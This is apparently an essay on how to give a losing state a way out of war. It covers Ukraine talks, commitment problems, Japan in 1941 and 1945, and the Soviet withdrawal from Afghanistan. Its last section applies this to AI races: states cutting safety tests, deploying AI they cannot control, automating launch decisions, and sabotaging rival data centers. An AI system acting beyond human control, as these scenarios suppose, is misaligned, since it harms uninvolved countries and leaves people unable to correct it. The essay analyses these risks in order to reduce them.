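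Freedman (2026), in *Can Putin be persuaded he is not winning?*, wrote that Ukraine was trying to achieve a "hurting stalemate", a term from the study of peace negotiations for a conflict that neither side can win and both find painful. He quoted William Zartman, who argued that parties settle when they reach this point, seizing on proposals that have usually been around for a long time. Freedman thought that simply weighing gains against losses should already have led Putin to look for a way out, since even complete success in Donetsk would win him a ruined and depopulated region full of unexploded shells.

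Zartman's idea has room for both sides of the old dispute. Applebaum's pressure makes an opponent ready to negotiate, and McTague's fig leaf must be available by then. But it is hard to know in advance when a stalemate hurts enough, and there is a risk of explaining every failed negotiation afterwards by saying that the time wasn't ripe.

Russia and Ukraine held their first peace talks in nine months in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, with American mediators. Zoria (2026), in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, reported that Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk and had come to discuss Europe's security order, not a ceasefire. The two sides agreed on a large exchange of prisoners. Rouhana (2026), in *Russia and Ukraine say some progress made at talks*, reported that little else was concrete. Ukraine still refused to give up the whole of the Donbas.

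According to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026), the American envoy Jared Kushner saw "significant progress" on guarantees for Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials thought a deal by the New Year was possible. Russia's chief negotiator, Vladimir Medinsky, who had also led its delegation in Istanbul in 2022, said that "every inch of our land will be returned to Russia". If he meant the four annexed regions, he was asking for much more than Donetsk, though he may have been speaking to a domestic audience.

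American officials now disagree about whether Putin wants an exit. On 2 December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told other NATO foreign ministers that Russia hadn't been serious about negotiating, according to Reuters' *Rubio says Russia not serious about Ukraine peace deal, sources say* (2026). Trump and his two main envoys, Kushner and Steve Witkoff, have repeatedly said that Moscow wants a deal. Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that Senator Chris Coons left a closed briefing on 1 December with the impression that the two envoys "don't have a plan".

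On 4 December, Kushner and Witkoff held a video meeting with Ukrainian, European and NATO officials to prepare a common position, including on postwar guarantees. The same day, Britain and France accused Russia of "blatant stalling tactics". Fenbert reported that the next round of talks had no date and that Russia had attacked Kyiv every day for the past week. The Europeans had only recently won a place in the talks, although any guarantee would depend heavily on them. In Abu Dhabi, Medinsky had said that Russia didn't understand in what capacity they were there.

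The Russian news outlet RBC reported that France, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania called on 6 December for an immediate ceasefire so that negotiations could begin. The Kremlin held that the parties should seek peace, not a temporary truce. Ukraine's supporters want the shooting to stop first because Russia uses its bombardment as leverage in the talks. Russia wants to agree terms first to keep that leverage, and because a ceasefire on the present line would leave Ukraine holding the part of Donetsk that Putin has been unable to capture.

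## When a whole state, and not only its leader, is cornered

Some leaders gamble because they fear losing power, and a safe retirement can remove that motive. The danger remains if other officials share the decision and believe that retreat would leave the country weaker or less respected. An amnesty might protect Vladimir Putin, for example, but it would mean little to a Russian general who thinks that an armed and hostile Ukraine endangers Russia, and that general might still be in office under Putin's successor.

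In Japan in 1941, a leader's safe exit from office did not prevent war. The prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, wanted to avoid war with the United States but couldn't persuade his army minister, and he resigned in October. He kept his liberty and his title, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than eight weeks later.

### A rival that cannot promise future restraint

A state may fight because its rival is growing stronger, even if neither side misunderstands the other. Suppose Aldova and Brenn share an income of 100 a year from a stretch of sea, and Brenn is building a much larger navy. Aldova would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war today. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the income and the winner would take the rest, so Aldova's expected income from fighting now is 0.6 × 80, or 48 a year.

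Once the new ships are ready, Brenn's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 80 percent. It could then get 64 a year by fighting, so it would accept no less in a negotiation, and Aldova could keep at most 36. Aldova therefore does better by attacking now.

Both governments would prefer a permanent even split to that war. Aldova would get 50 instead of 48, and Brenn would get 50 instead of the 32 it could expect from fighting today. But Brenn will have a strong reason to reopen the deal when its ships are ready, and no court can stop it. Brenn could offer Aldova the entire 100 this year as compensation, but Aldova would then get 36 a year, and within about five years it would be worse off than if it had fought.

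Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let *p* be the rising state's present chance of winning, Δ the coming increase in that chance, and *d* the share of the prize that war destroys. If the prize is worth 1 a year, fighting now gives the declining state (1 − p)(1 − d), while waiting leaves it at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If it cares enough about the future, it attacks when the first is larger, which simplifies to

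Δ > d / (1 − d).

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one, but if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. Very destructive weapons should therefore make such wars rarer, if leaders expect the destruction.

Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war*, stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and so endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

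This problem is harder than the doubts about assurances that Pauly describes, because a friendly record doesn't solve it. Aldova may be certain that Brenn's present government means well and still expect a future one to use its navy. A change in the balance of power itself could help. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Brenn could sell Aldova some of the new ships, or build them more slowly. Powell's condition depends on how far power shifts between one bargain and the next, so the same growth spread over many years may not cause a war.

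A concession can also shift the military balance. Sechser attributes Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939 to concern for its reputation, but Fearon points out that Finland also expected Stalin to use the territory to press for more. Powell finds that a state can safely give up territory in small pieces if each piece changes the military balance only slightly. Giving up a mountain pass or a river line may change the balance all at once.

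Powell also shows that two countries can go to war even when there is a division that each, as a whole, would accept. If winning a war makes a ruling faction more likely to stay in power, it may prefer a large share of what is left after the war to a smaller share of a richer country at peace. A foreign government can therefore offer the country a fair bargain but have nothing that would persuade the faction to accept it.

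Economic growth, a new weapon or a fuel cut-off can shift power quickly, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds advanced AI to these causes.

### Humiliation and lost rank

States also fight over their standing. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart defines humiliation as the emotional response to a loss of status that people think their country didn't deserve. *The Consequences of Defeat* (Barnhart, 2021) found that recently defeated states were more likely to start disputes than states that had won, drawn or not fought. According to *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews with her reply, her book puts the increase at 42 percent over the ten years after a defeat. The disputes she counted range from threats to full-scale war.

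A humiliated state often turns on bystanders. Barnhart (2017), in *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*, studied territorial changes from 1816 to 2000 and found that great powers that had lost land against their will rarely took revenge on the state that had taken it. They were more likely to seize territory from weaker states, which carried less risk of a second humiliation. France, for example, lost a war and territory to Germany in 1871, then annexed Tunisia in 1881 with encouragement from the German chancellor, who wanted to distract it from its lost provinces.

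Barnhart also attributes the Soviet nuclear buildup of the late 1960s to the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis. The grievance had outlasted Khrushchev, whose colleagues blamed him and had removed him from office several years earlier.

To test the psychology, Barnhart had some Americans read short descriptions of American military failures or of other countries ignoring American rights. These readers then supported aggressive policies more than people who had read nothing. Anger explained more of the difference than humiliation or shame did.

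The reviewers in the roundtable found weaknesses in this evidence. Michael Masterson points out that defeat also changes a country's economy, politics and military doctrine, any of which might lead to later disputes. He also notes that Barnhart chose historical cases in which conflict followed. Joseph Parent warns against taking leaders at their word, since calling something a humiliation helps justify an extreme response. A government that wants to build a golden bridge has the same problem, because its opponent can claim that any terms are humiliating.

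Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, tested whether fear of losing status makes people keep investing in something that is failing. He recruited 77 officials and military officers from an executive program at Harvard, and 64 other adults from the Boston area with similar backgrounds. Some participants wrote about how their colleagues might come to think less of them, while others wrote about gaining status at work or about a typical workday.

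Everyone then played a game that gave them half an island and 100 soldiers, each worth ten cents. They could stop and keep the money or spend soldiers trying to capture the rest of the island for a $200 prize. Renshon had rigged the game so that players lost ground every round. Those who had written about losing status spent somewhat more overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect depended on how powerful people were in their working lives. When they felt their status was at risk, people with little power wasted more money and powerful people wasted less.

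Renshon allows that heads of government may also be susceptible, since a leader who thinks the country is declining may feel weak despite the office. That is plausible, but he had no clear prediction about how power would matter, and his sample was small, with 141 people divided among several conditions. He also notes that replacing whoever made a bad decision often fails to stop it, because successors go to great lengths to justify what they inherit. Richard Nixon, for example, campaigned on cutting America's losses in Vietnam but found this extremely difficult.

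### Japan and the oil embargo, 1941

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years and bought most of its oil from the United States. On 24 July, President Franklin Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to French Indochina's raw materials if it left the colony neutral. The next day, Japanese troops moved into the south of the colony, which gave them bases within reach of Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch supported him, and Japan could no longer buy the oil it needed.

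The US Army historian Louis Morton describes Tokyo's surprise in *Japan's Decision for War*. The head of Japan's economic planning board predicted a collapse within two years and wanted an immediate decision on war or peace. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time and advised an agreement with Washington. The navy also expected its strength relative to the American fleet to fall from about 70 percent in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, because the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding program.

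*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) classes Japan as a weak but rising state and objects that the models of Fearon and Powell can't explain why it didn't keep the peace while it grew. The embargo may answer part of this objection because, whatever Japan's prospects had been in 1940, its leaders now believed that they were getting weaker every month. They had brought this on themselves by expanding, but it still gave them a reason to fight soon.

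No single person could have stopped the war by accepting a private deal. On 6 September, Japan's leaders met in the emperor's presence and agreed to keep negotiating but to prepare for war if there was no reasonable hope of success by early October. On 12 October, Konoye asked his senior ministers for more time. The navy minister wouldn't commit himself. General Hideki Tojo, the army minister, rejected Washington's main demand, that Japan withdraw its troops from China. He argued that withdrawal would waste everything Japan had fought for there and endanger its hold on Manchuria and Korea.

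Tojo replaced Konoye on 18 October, with instructions from the emperor to reconsider the whole policy and ignore the September decision. His government met almost continuously for more than two weeks and reached largely the same conclusion. Tojo was hardly a neutral choice, but any prime minister would have faced the same oil figures and the army's position in China.

Japan then prepared two final proposals, A and B. The United States rejected Proposal A, a general settlement that would have left Japanese troops in parts of China for about 25 years. On 20 November, Japan's ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura, delivered Proposal B, a more limited arrangement. American officials knew from decoded Japanese messages that it was Tokyo's last offer.

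Washington drafted a temporary settlement in reply, which it called a *modus vivendi*. The version of 22 November, in the U.S. Department of State's *Draft of Proposed "Modus Vivendi" With Japan*, would have lasted three months unless both governments renewed it. Two days later, Secretary of State Cordell Hull showed allied diplomats a revised version. Richard Casey, the Australian minister, took notes and reported the terms home in *Cablegram 1021* (Casey, 1941). They included monthly sales of oil for civilian use.

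| Subject | Japan's Proposal B, 20 November | American temporary draft, never offered | American note of 26 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indochina | Leave the south now and the north after a peace | Leave the south and keep at most 25,000 troops in the north | Withdraw all forces |
| China | The United States would not interfere with Japan's peace efforts | The United States would not object to talks or an armistice | Withdraw all forces and support only Chiang Kai-shek's government |
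| Trade and oil | Resume trade and supply Japan with oil | Ease the freeze and sell limited amounts of oil | End the freeze and negotiate a trade agreement |
| Duration | Until a wider peace | Three months, renewable | Permanent |

The American army and navy wanted the temporary settlement because they needed time. China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and Winston Churchill supported him. Reports also arrived of Japanese troopships heading south. On 26 November Hull gave the Japanese only the permanent terms, though historians disagree about which of these pressures mattered most. Saburo Kurusu, an envoy Tokyo had sent to help Nomura, asked whether this was the answer to Japan's proposal. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941), Hull said he had to respond this way because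 of so much "turmoil and confusion" among the public in both countries.

The note may have looked harsher in Tokyo than Hull intended. The outline of 22 November had excluded Manchuria, which Japan had controlled since 1931, from the demand for withdrawal. The final text asked Japan to leave "China" and didn't mention Manchuria, so Japanese leaders could assume they would lose it too. They treated the note as an ultimatum, although it was headed "tentative and without commitment" (*Hull Note*, 1941, The World and Japan Database). According to the *Data commentary* by JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, another conference in the emperor's presence approved war on 1 December.

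The temporary offer might have delayed the attack. The fleet bound for Hawaii had already sailed, but Morton found that Japanese plans required it to stop if the talks succeeded, even after the final order. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo had fought hard in the cabinet for Proposal B, and a serious answer would have given him something to defend. Within two weeks, the Soviet army was driving the Germans back from Moscow, which might have made Japanese officers less confident that their ally would win.

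The draft truce was still a poor way to reassure a declining state. Washington could have stopped the oil again in February, when the American fleet would have been stronger and Japan would have missed its best season for an invasion. General Leonard Gerow, a U.S. Army planner, supported the truce partly because it would let the United States finish its defenses in the Philippines. Japan would have wanted enough oil to fill its tanks, but Washington could reasonably fear that Japan would use a full reserve to start the war later. The draft also left the future of China unsettled. It would probably have delayed war by weeks or months, and that delay may have been worth having, but a lasting peace required a concession that the Japanese army had just brought down a government to avoid.

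### The emperor and Japan's surrender, 1945

Four years later, Togo was again foreign minister, and Japan was still fighting a war it had already lost. On 26 July 1945, the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had wanted it to say that Japan might keep its emperor, but the final text didn't mention the emperor.

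Between 6 and 9 August, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union, which Japan had hoped would mediate, declared war. The six men who directed Japan's war effort split evenly. Togo, the prime minister and the navy minister were willing to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the two chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals, and avoid or limit an occupation. Emperor Hirohito broke the tie in Togo's favor.

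Japan's message of 10 August 1945 accepted the Potsdam Declaration on condition that the emperor kept his prerogatives as a sovereign ruler. Agreeing to this condition would have obliged the Allies to leave him in charge, while rejecting it might have prolonged the war. The winning side also faced an audience cost, since Secretary of State James Byrnes feared that American voters would turn on President Harry Truman if he seemed to retreat from unconditional surrender.

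Byrnes replied that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied supreme commander, and that the "freely expressed will of the Japanese people" would determine Japan's form of government. He didn't promise that Japan could keep the emperor, but his wording implied that there would still be an emperor under the commander's authority.

In Tokyo, each side read the reply in a way that supported its own position. Togo's ministry translated "subject to" with a mild phrase that meant the emperor would work under restrictions, while army officers used a word closer to "subordinate". Anami and the chiefs of staff objected that the people could abolish the throne, and the prime minister wavered for a time. Most of the cabinet favored acceptance, but its decisions normally had to be unanimous. On 14 August, Hirohito said that the reply satisfied him and told the ministers to accept it.

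That night, a group of officers killed the commander of the Imperial Guard and occupied the palace grounds, hoping to stop the surrender broadcast. Senior commanders refused to join them, and the revolt collapsed by morning. Anami, who had signed the surrender with the rest of the cabinet and declined to support the revolt, killed himself.

The ambiguous letter that freed an American aircrew in China in 2001 let the two governments tell their publics different stories. Byrnes's wording, by contrast, had to persuade rival factions who were reading the same text together, and it would probably have failed without an arbiter they all felt bound to obey. By leaving the throne in place, the Allies also kept the one institution that could order millions of soldiers to stop fighting.

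Stimson and others later argued that an earlier promise about the emperor might have ended the war sooner. The evidence is mixed. In July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow urged Togo to accept unconditional surrender with an exception for the imperial house, and Togo refused. In August, even after both bombs and the Soviet attack, three of the six leaders still wanted more than that exception. Japan had to give up control of its forces, so it was surrendering with one softened term, not taking an off-ramp. But that term protected the imperial house, which every faction valued and none could secure by changing prime ministers.

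### The Soviet departure from Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to rescue a communist government. Three Soviet leaders died in office with the war still going on before Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985. By late 1986, Gorbachev and his colleagues wanted to withdraw within about two years. They could have done so without anyone's agreement, but Gorbachev worried that allies in India and Africa would see a sudden departure as proof that Moscow abandoned its friends.

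The United Nations had been running talks on Afghanistan since 1982. On 14 April 1988 in Geneva, Afghanistan and Pakistan agreed not to interfere in each other's affairs and to let refugees return. The United States and the Soviet Union signed as guarantors. More than 100,000 Soviet troops would leave over nine months starting on 15 May, half of them in the first three months.

The accords let Moscow present a military failure as its contribution to an international settlement, and gave it equal rank with Washington as a guarantor. The timetable gave Soviet commanders time to hand over bases and arrange truces with some of the guerrillas along the roads, and gave the Afghan government months to take over the defense of its cities. The last Soviet units crossed the border on 15 February 1989, the accords' deadline.

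Weapons supplies were harder to settle because Washington wanted both superpowers to stop arming their Afghan clients, and Moscow refused to abandon Kabul. The United States therefore signed but stated that it would keep supplying the guerrillas as long as the Soviet Union supplied the government. This contradicted Pakistan's promise of non-interference, since the American weapons went through Pakistan. Both superpowers knew this, and Moscow signed anyway. The guerrillas had no part in the accords and rejected them.

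President Mohammad Najibullah's government lasted three years, with large deliveries of Soviet food, fuel and arms, although many observers had expected it to fall within months. It repelled a major attack on the city of Jalalabad in 1989. In September 1991, Moscow and Washington agreed to stop supplying weapons at the start of 1992. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Najibullah's government collapsed in April 1992. Rival guerrilla factions then destroyed much of Kabul in a civil war. The Taliban killed Najibullah in 1996.

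The exit from Afghanistan worked for the Soviet state. It lost an expensive war without a rout, and its client government survived long enough for its fall to look separate from the Soviet withdrawal. In 2021, the Taliban took Kabul before the last American troops had left, and the reviewers of Barnhart's book noted that commentators widely called that withdrawal humiliating.

The Soviet Union let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe in 1989 and didn't attack a weaker country to restore its pride. Barnhart expects some humiliated states to withdraw while they recover, so her theory can account for this, but Gorbachev's own aims are a simpler explanation. Afghanistan was never vital to Soviet security, which made an exit from it much easier to design than one for Japan in 1941.

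### What an offer to a state has to include

Aldova's president could accept a villa and an amnesty from Brenn without consulting anyone, but an offer to Aldova as a state needs the approval of her cabinet, which might overrule her. Brenn therefore needs to know who can block a withdrawal and what each of them fears. In 1941, an offer of oil would have addressed the Japanese navy's main worry, but the army cared more about China. In 1945, both the army and the navy cared about preserving the throne.

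Aldova would also have to remain able to protect itself after Brenn became stronger. Brenn would need to offer more than a promise of goodwill. It could limit its new navy in a way that inspectors can count, or let Aldova fortify its other islands before the soldiers leave. Coastal guns are better than a large fuel reserve because Aldova can't easily use them to start another war. If Brenn wants territory or weapons in return, it should avoid asking for the one harbor or mountain pass on which Aldova's defense depends.

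The agreement has to outlast the people who sign it, on both sides. Brenn's legislature could ratify it, and a third country could hold money that Brenn forfeits if it cheats. A secret assurance like the one Kennedy gave Khrushchev suits a single action due within a few months, but it is weak protection against a rival that will be stronger for decades. The terms should also last longer than the period in which Aldova expects to fall behind, so a three-month truce is too short.

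Aldova's officials will care about their country's rank as well as its safety. A permanent seat on the fishing commission, or equal status as a guarantor of the settlement, would give a later government something to lose by breaking the settlement. When Germany encouraged France to take Tunisia, it used a third country's territory to satisfy France. Brenn has to satisfy Aldova without doing the same.

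All this requires Brenn to give up more than a villa. If its navy really will give it the upper hand, its leaders have to accept less than they could win by waiting, and they have to explain to their own voters why they are limiting a fleet that is about to make the country safer.

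## Whether a way out could keep a losing state from a reckless AI gamble

Aldova's night attack on the warships would mostly harm Aldova and Brenn. But a state losing an AI race, or a war in which AI might help, could deploy a system that nobody can control, which might harm uninvolved countries as much as the state itself. No government is publicly known to have done this, so arguments about preventing it rest on mathematical models and analogies with older crises.

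In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mainly worry that rivals might attack the United States to stop it from building very powerful AI. They add in a footnote that the fear that might drive rivals to attack could also push foreign governments into "increasingly reckless AI development and deployment practices" as they try to keep up.

### What a losing state might try

One gamble is to cut safety work. Before releasing a new AI system, developers can spend time and computing power checking that it does what they intended and that they can stop it. A state that is behind can save both by checking less. Outsiders may not notice, and no minister has to make a dramatic decision, because companies do most of this work and can drop one test at a time.

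A state can also give an untrusted system military or political power. A government losing a war might let AI direct its forces faster than officers can review the orders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating part of a retaliatory launch. A state could also hand over power gradually. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a series of small, sensible-looking decisions that leaves humans with only a marginal role, because an army without AI would be outmatched.

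Attacking the rival's project is a different kind of gamble. A state could hack a data center, bribe an insider or fire missiles without relying on an AI system it distrusts. The reasoning is the old argument for striking before a rival grows too strong, and the main danger is war between nuclear powers.

An exit that prevents one of these gambles may do nothing about another. A security guarantee might persuade a cabinet not to bomb a data center, but it won't stop an engineer from skipping tests to meet a deadline. A government losing a war needs a tolerable way to end it, and an agreement about AI research is unlikely to provide one.

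### Do those behind really take more risk?

Most work on this question builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

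A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus the *enmity* between them, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With two teams at full enmity, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5, while a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster if it wins. But the more capable team still wins, so a weak team's recklessness does damage only if its rivals are even weaker.

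The result changes when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader always wins, so the runner-up gains nothing by cutting safety further. The danger comes instead from the leader, which cuts safety more when its lead is narrow. People who cite the model to show that losers gamble are relying on only one of its cases.

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every version of the model. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both teams know them, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster at full enmity and 42 percent at half. A golden bridge for the loser of an AI race would lower enmity in this sense, because a rival's victory would no longer seem as bad as a catastrophe.

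*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows the losing state's position more clearly. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything. Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that draws on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the assumptions, both states pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

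Suppose two states are level in a winner-take-all race to superintelligence, with moderate uncertainty about whether it is possible. Each will join a pause if it thinks losing control would be at least about 0.76 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both pause, the same formulas give a different result. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard joins only if it thinks losing control would be at least 2.1 times as bad as winning safely would be good.

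If winning brings only half as much advantage over the loser, the laggard's figure drops from 2.1 to about 0.55. In this model, treating the loser better is a very effective way to get it to stop. Some of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. The assumptions are more open to dispute, especially that each state acts like a single person and chooses only once.

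*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, fear of coming second makes both sides deploy early, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving now and waiting. This reasoning makes sense if the rival is going to deploy anyway, but less sense if stopping would persuade the rival to stop too, which is why these models give different results for a moratorium.

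In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether it is in a state's interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They argue that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### What the gamble looks like to the gambler

Suppose that deploying a system it does not trust gives a losing state a 10 percent chance of victory, which is worth 100, and a 5 percent chance of losing control, which it values at −50. In the remaining cases it simply loses, which is worth 0. The gamble is worth

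0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7.5.

The gamble is worth 7.5, which still beats a retreat worth 5. Without the one-in-twenty risk of losing control, the same chance of victory would be worth 10, so the risk lowers the gamble's value by only a quarter.

| Case | Chance of victory | Chance of losing control | Value of losing control | Value of gamble | Value of retreat | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
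| Starting point | 10% | 5% | −50 | 7.5 | 5 | Gamble |
| A better exit | 10% | 5% | −50 | 7.5 | 15 | Retreat |
| The state fears losing control more | 10% | 5% | −150 | 2.5 | 5 | Retreat |
| It thinks losing control is no worse than defeat | 10% | 5% | 0 | 10 | 5 | Gamble |
| A threat of sabotage lowers its chance of winning | 6% | 5% | −50 | 3.5 | 5 | Retreat |
| The same threat also makes retreat look unsafe | 6% | 5% | −50 | 3.5 | 2 | Gamble |
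| A rival shares its safety research | 10% | 1% | −50 | 9.5 | 5 | Gamble |

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who see little difference between losing control of AI and losing to a rival could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. They compare this thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

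This calculation leaves out harm to other countries. If a loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm to the rest of the world on the same scale, the gamble imposes an expected loss of 50 on everyone else, while the state taking it has an expected gain of 2.5 over retreating.

An opponent therefore has more reason to be generous than it would in an ordinary war. By raising the value of retreat from 5 to 8, it could remove an expected loss many times larger, and other countries would have good reason to help pay. But the losing state can work this out too, so it could pretend to be more reckless than it is and ask for payment again the following year.

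These numbers are invented, and a real cabinet wouldn't know the chance of losing control to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty probably makes gambling more likely, since ministers who want to go ahead can find an expert with a low estimate.

### Sharing the benefits

A state leading in AI could offer its rivals a share of the medicines, economic growth and computing power that AI might produce. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper, uses the 2013 race model to study a version for companies, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits.

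Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version for governments in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and use that lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually prefer to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

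The offer makes backing down more attractive, but an adversary has to accept military inferiority to get it. China's leaders might want the medicines and still worry about what a stronger coalition committed to spreading democracy would do next. They would see a danger to the ruling party as well as to the country, and economic benefits alone would not remove it.

Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection to an argument by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In June 2024, he argued that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work and let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. They point out that this assumes China would not attack first, and would then either give in to intimidation or be disarmed with acceptable losses.

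The losing state also has to judge whether the winner would keep sharing. If an exit is worth 15 when the winner keeps its promise and 0 when it doesn't, a state whose gamble is worth 7.5 needs to be more than 50 percent confident in that promise. If the exit requires it to surrender its best chips, so that a broken promise would leave it at −20, it needs to be about 79 percent confident. Benefits that start before the losing state gives anything up would be more convincing. Drugs are safer to share early than computing power, which the recipient could use to rejoin the race.

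### Stopping together

A mutual moratorium is easier on a losing state's pride than a one-sided offer, because both governments accept the same restriction and neither has to admit that it is behind. It also stops the leader from pulling further ahead, which is probably what the losing state wants most. The leader gives up more, so it will agree only if it fears losing control of AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium won't work. Military planners want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and nobody has a reliable way to check that the other side has stopped. Each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so it would secretly continue too.

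Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long a verified pause could last. In the model, a follower starts six months behind and learns much of what it knows from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can use that time to discover cheating and restart its own research.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so even if nobody cheats at first, a country that later decides to cheat can reach the frozen frontier sooner. After two years, the follower needs less than six months to catch up, down from 12. Deterring a secret restart then takes more monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to one of the countries.

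In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Matched safety research in both countries extends the limit to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. Gan's figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause would have to restrict chips as well as research, or become much cheaper to monitor.

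A moratorium could therefore be a good way to gain time but a poor permanent settlement. A losing state would also want to know what happens when it ends, because if the leading state will resume from a stronger position, the pause only delays the losing state's decision about whether to gamble.

### Promising not to crush the loser

A security guarantee addresses the losing state's fear most directly. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. They find that persuading them would be very difficult in the worst case, where everyone is certain that the United States will get such an advantage.

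The winner might not keep its promise to the loser once it has so much power. A president today might fear the damage to America's reputation from breaking its word, but a country that dominated all the others would have less reason to care. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds. This is a severe form of the assurance dilemma, because the winner may eventually need nothing from the loser.

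Making sacrifices to show peaceful intentions doesn't solve this problem. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a peaceful one to calm them until it is ready, so it will make the same sacrifices. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it attacked and recover if it didn't. But the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination, and one that valuable would be hard to arrange.

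Another option is to make an attack impossible. Developers could train American AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or leave out the most threatening abilities. Nobody can yet make such refusals reliable. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems, that nobody had altered the known ones, and that those systems would not help build less restrained successors.

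A real adversary would be less certain than this worst case assumes. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to attack. It may also expect to catch up later. The guarantee then only has to reassure the adversary enough to make a gamble unattractive, and only while the gap lasts. Several weak assurances might together be enough, although nobody has tested this theoretical argument on a worried government.

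### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely mainly on threats. They argue that the AI powers already live under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a term modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for dominance or seems likely to lose control of its AI, its rivals will disable the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort.

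In the calculation, sabotage lowers the gambler's chance of winning, while the other proposals make retreat a better option. Sabotage could also help a state that is behind. If that state could stop the leader on its own, it would not need to trust the leader's promises and would have less reason to take risks with its own AI.

Still, the policy turns one of the gambles, attacking a rival's project, into a normal tool of statecraft. When a training run is damaged, states may be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack or an accident. The policy is also easier to apply to large data centers than to the gambles a desperate state might actually choose. Satellites can find a data center, but they can't show that a company has dropped a safety test or that an army has stopped reviewing its software's orders.

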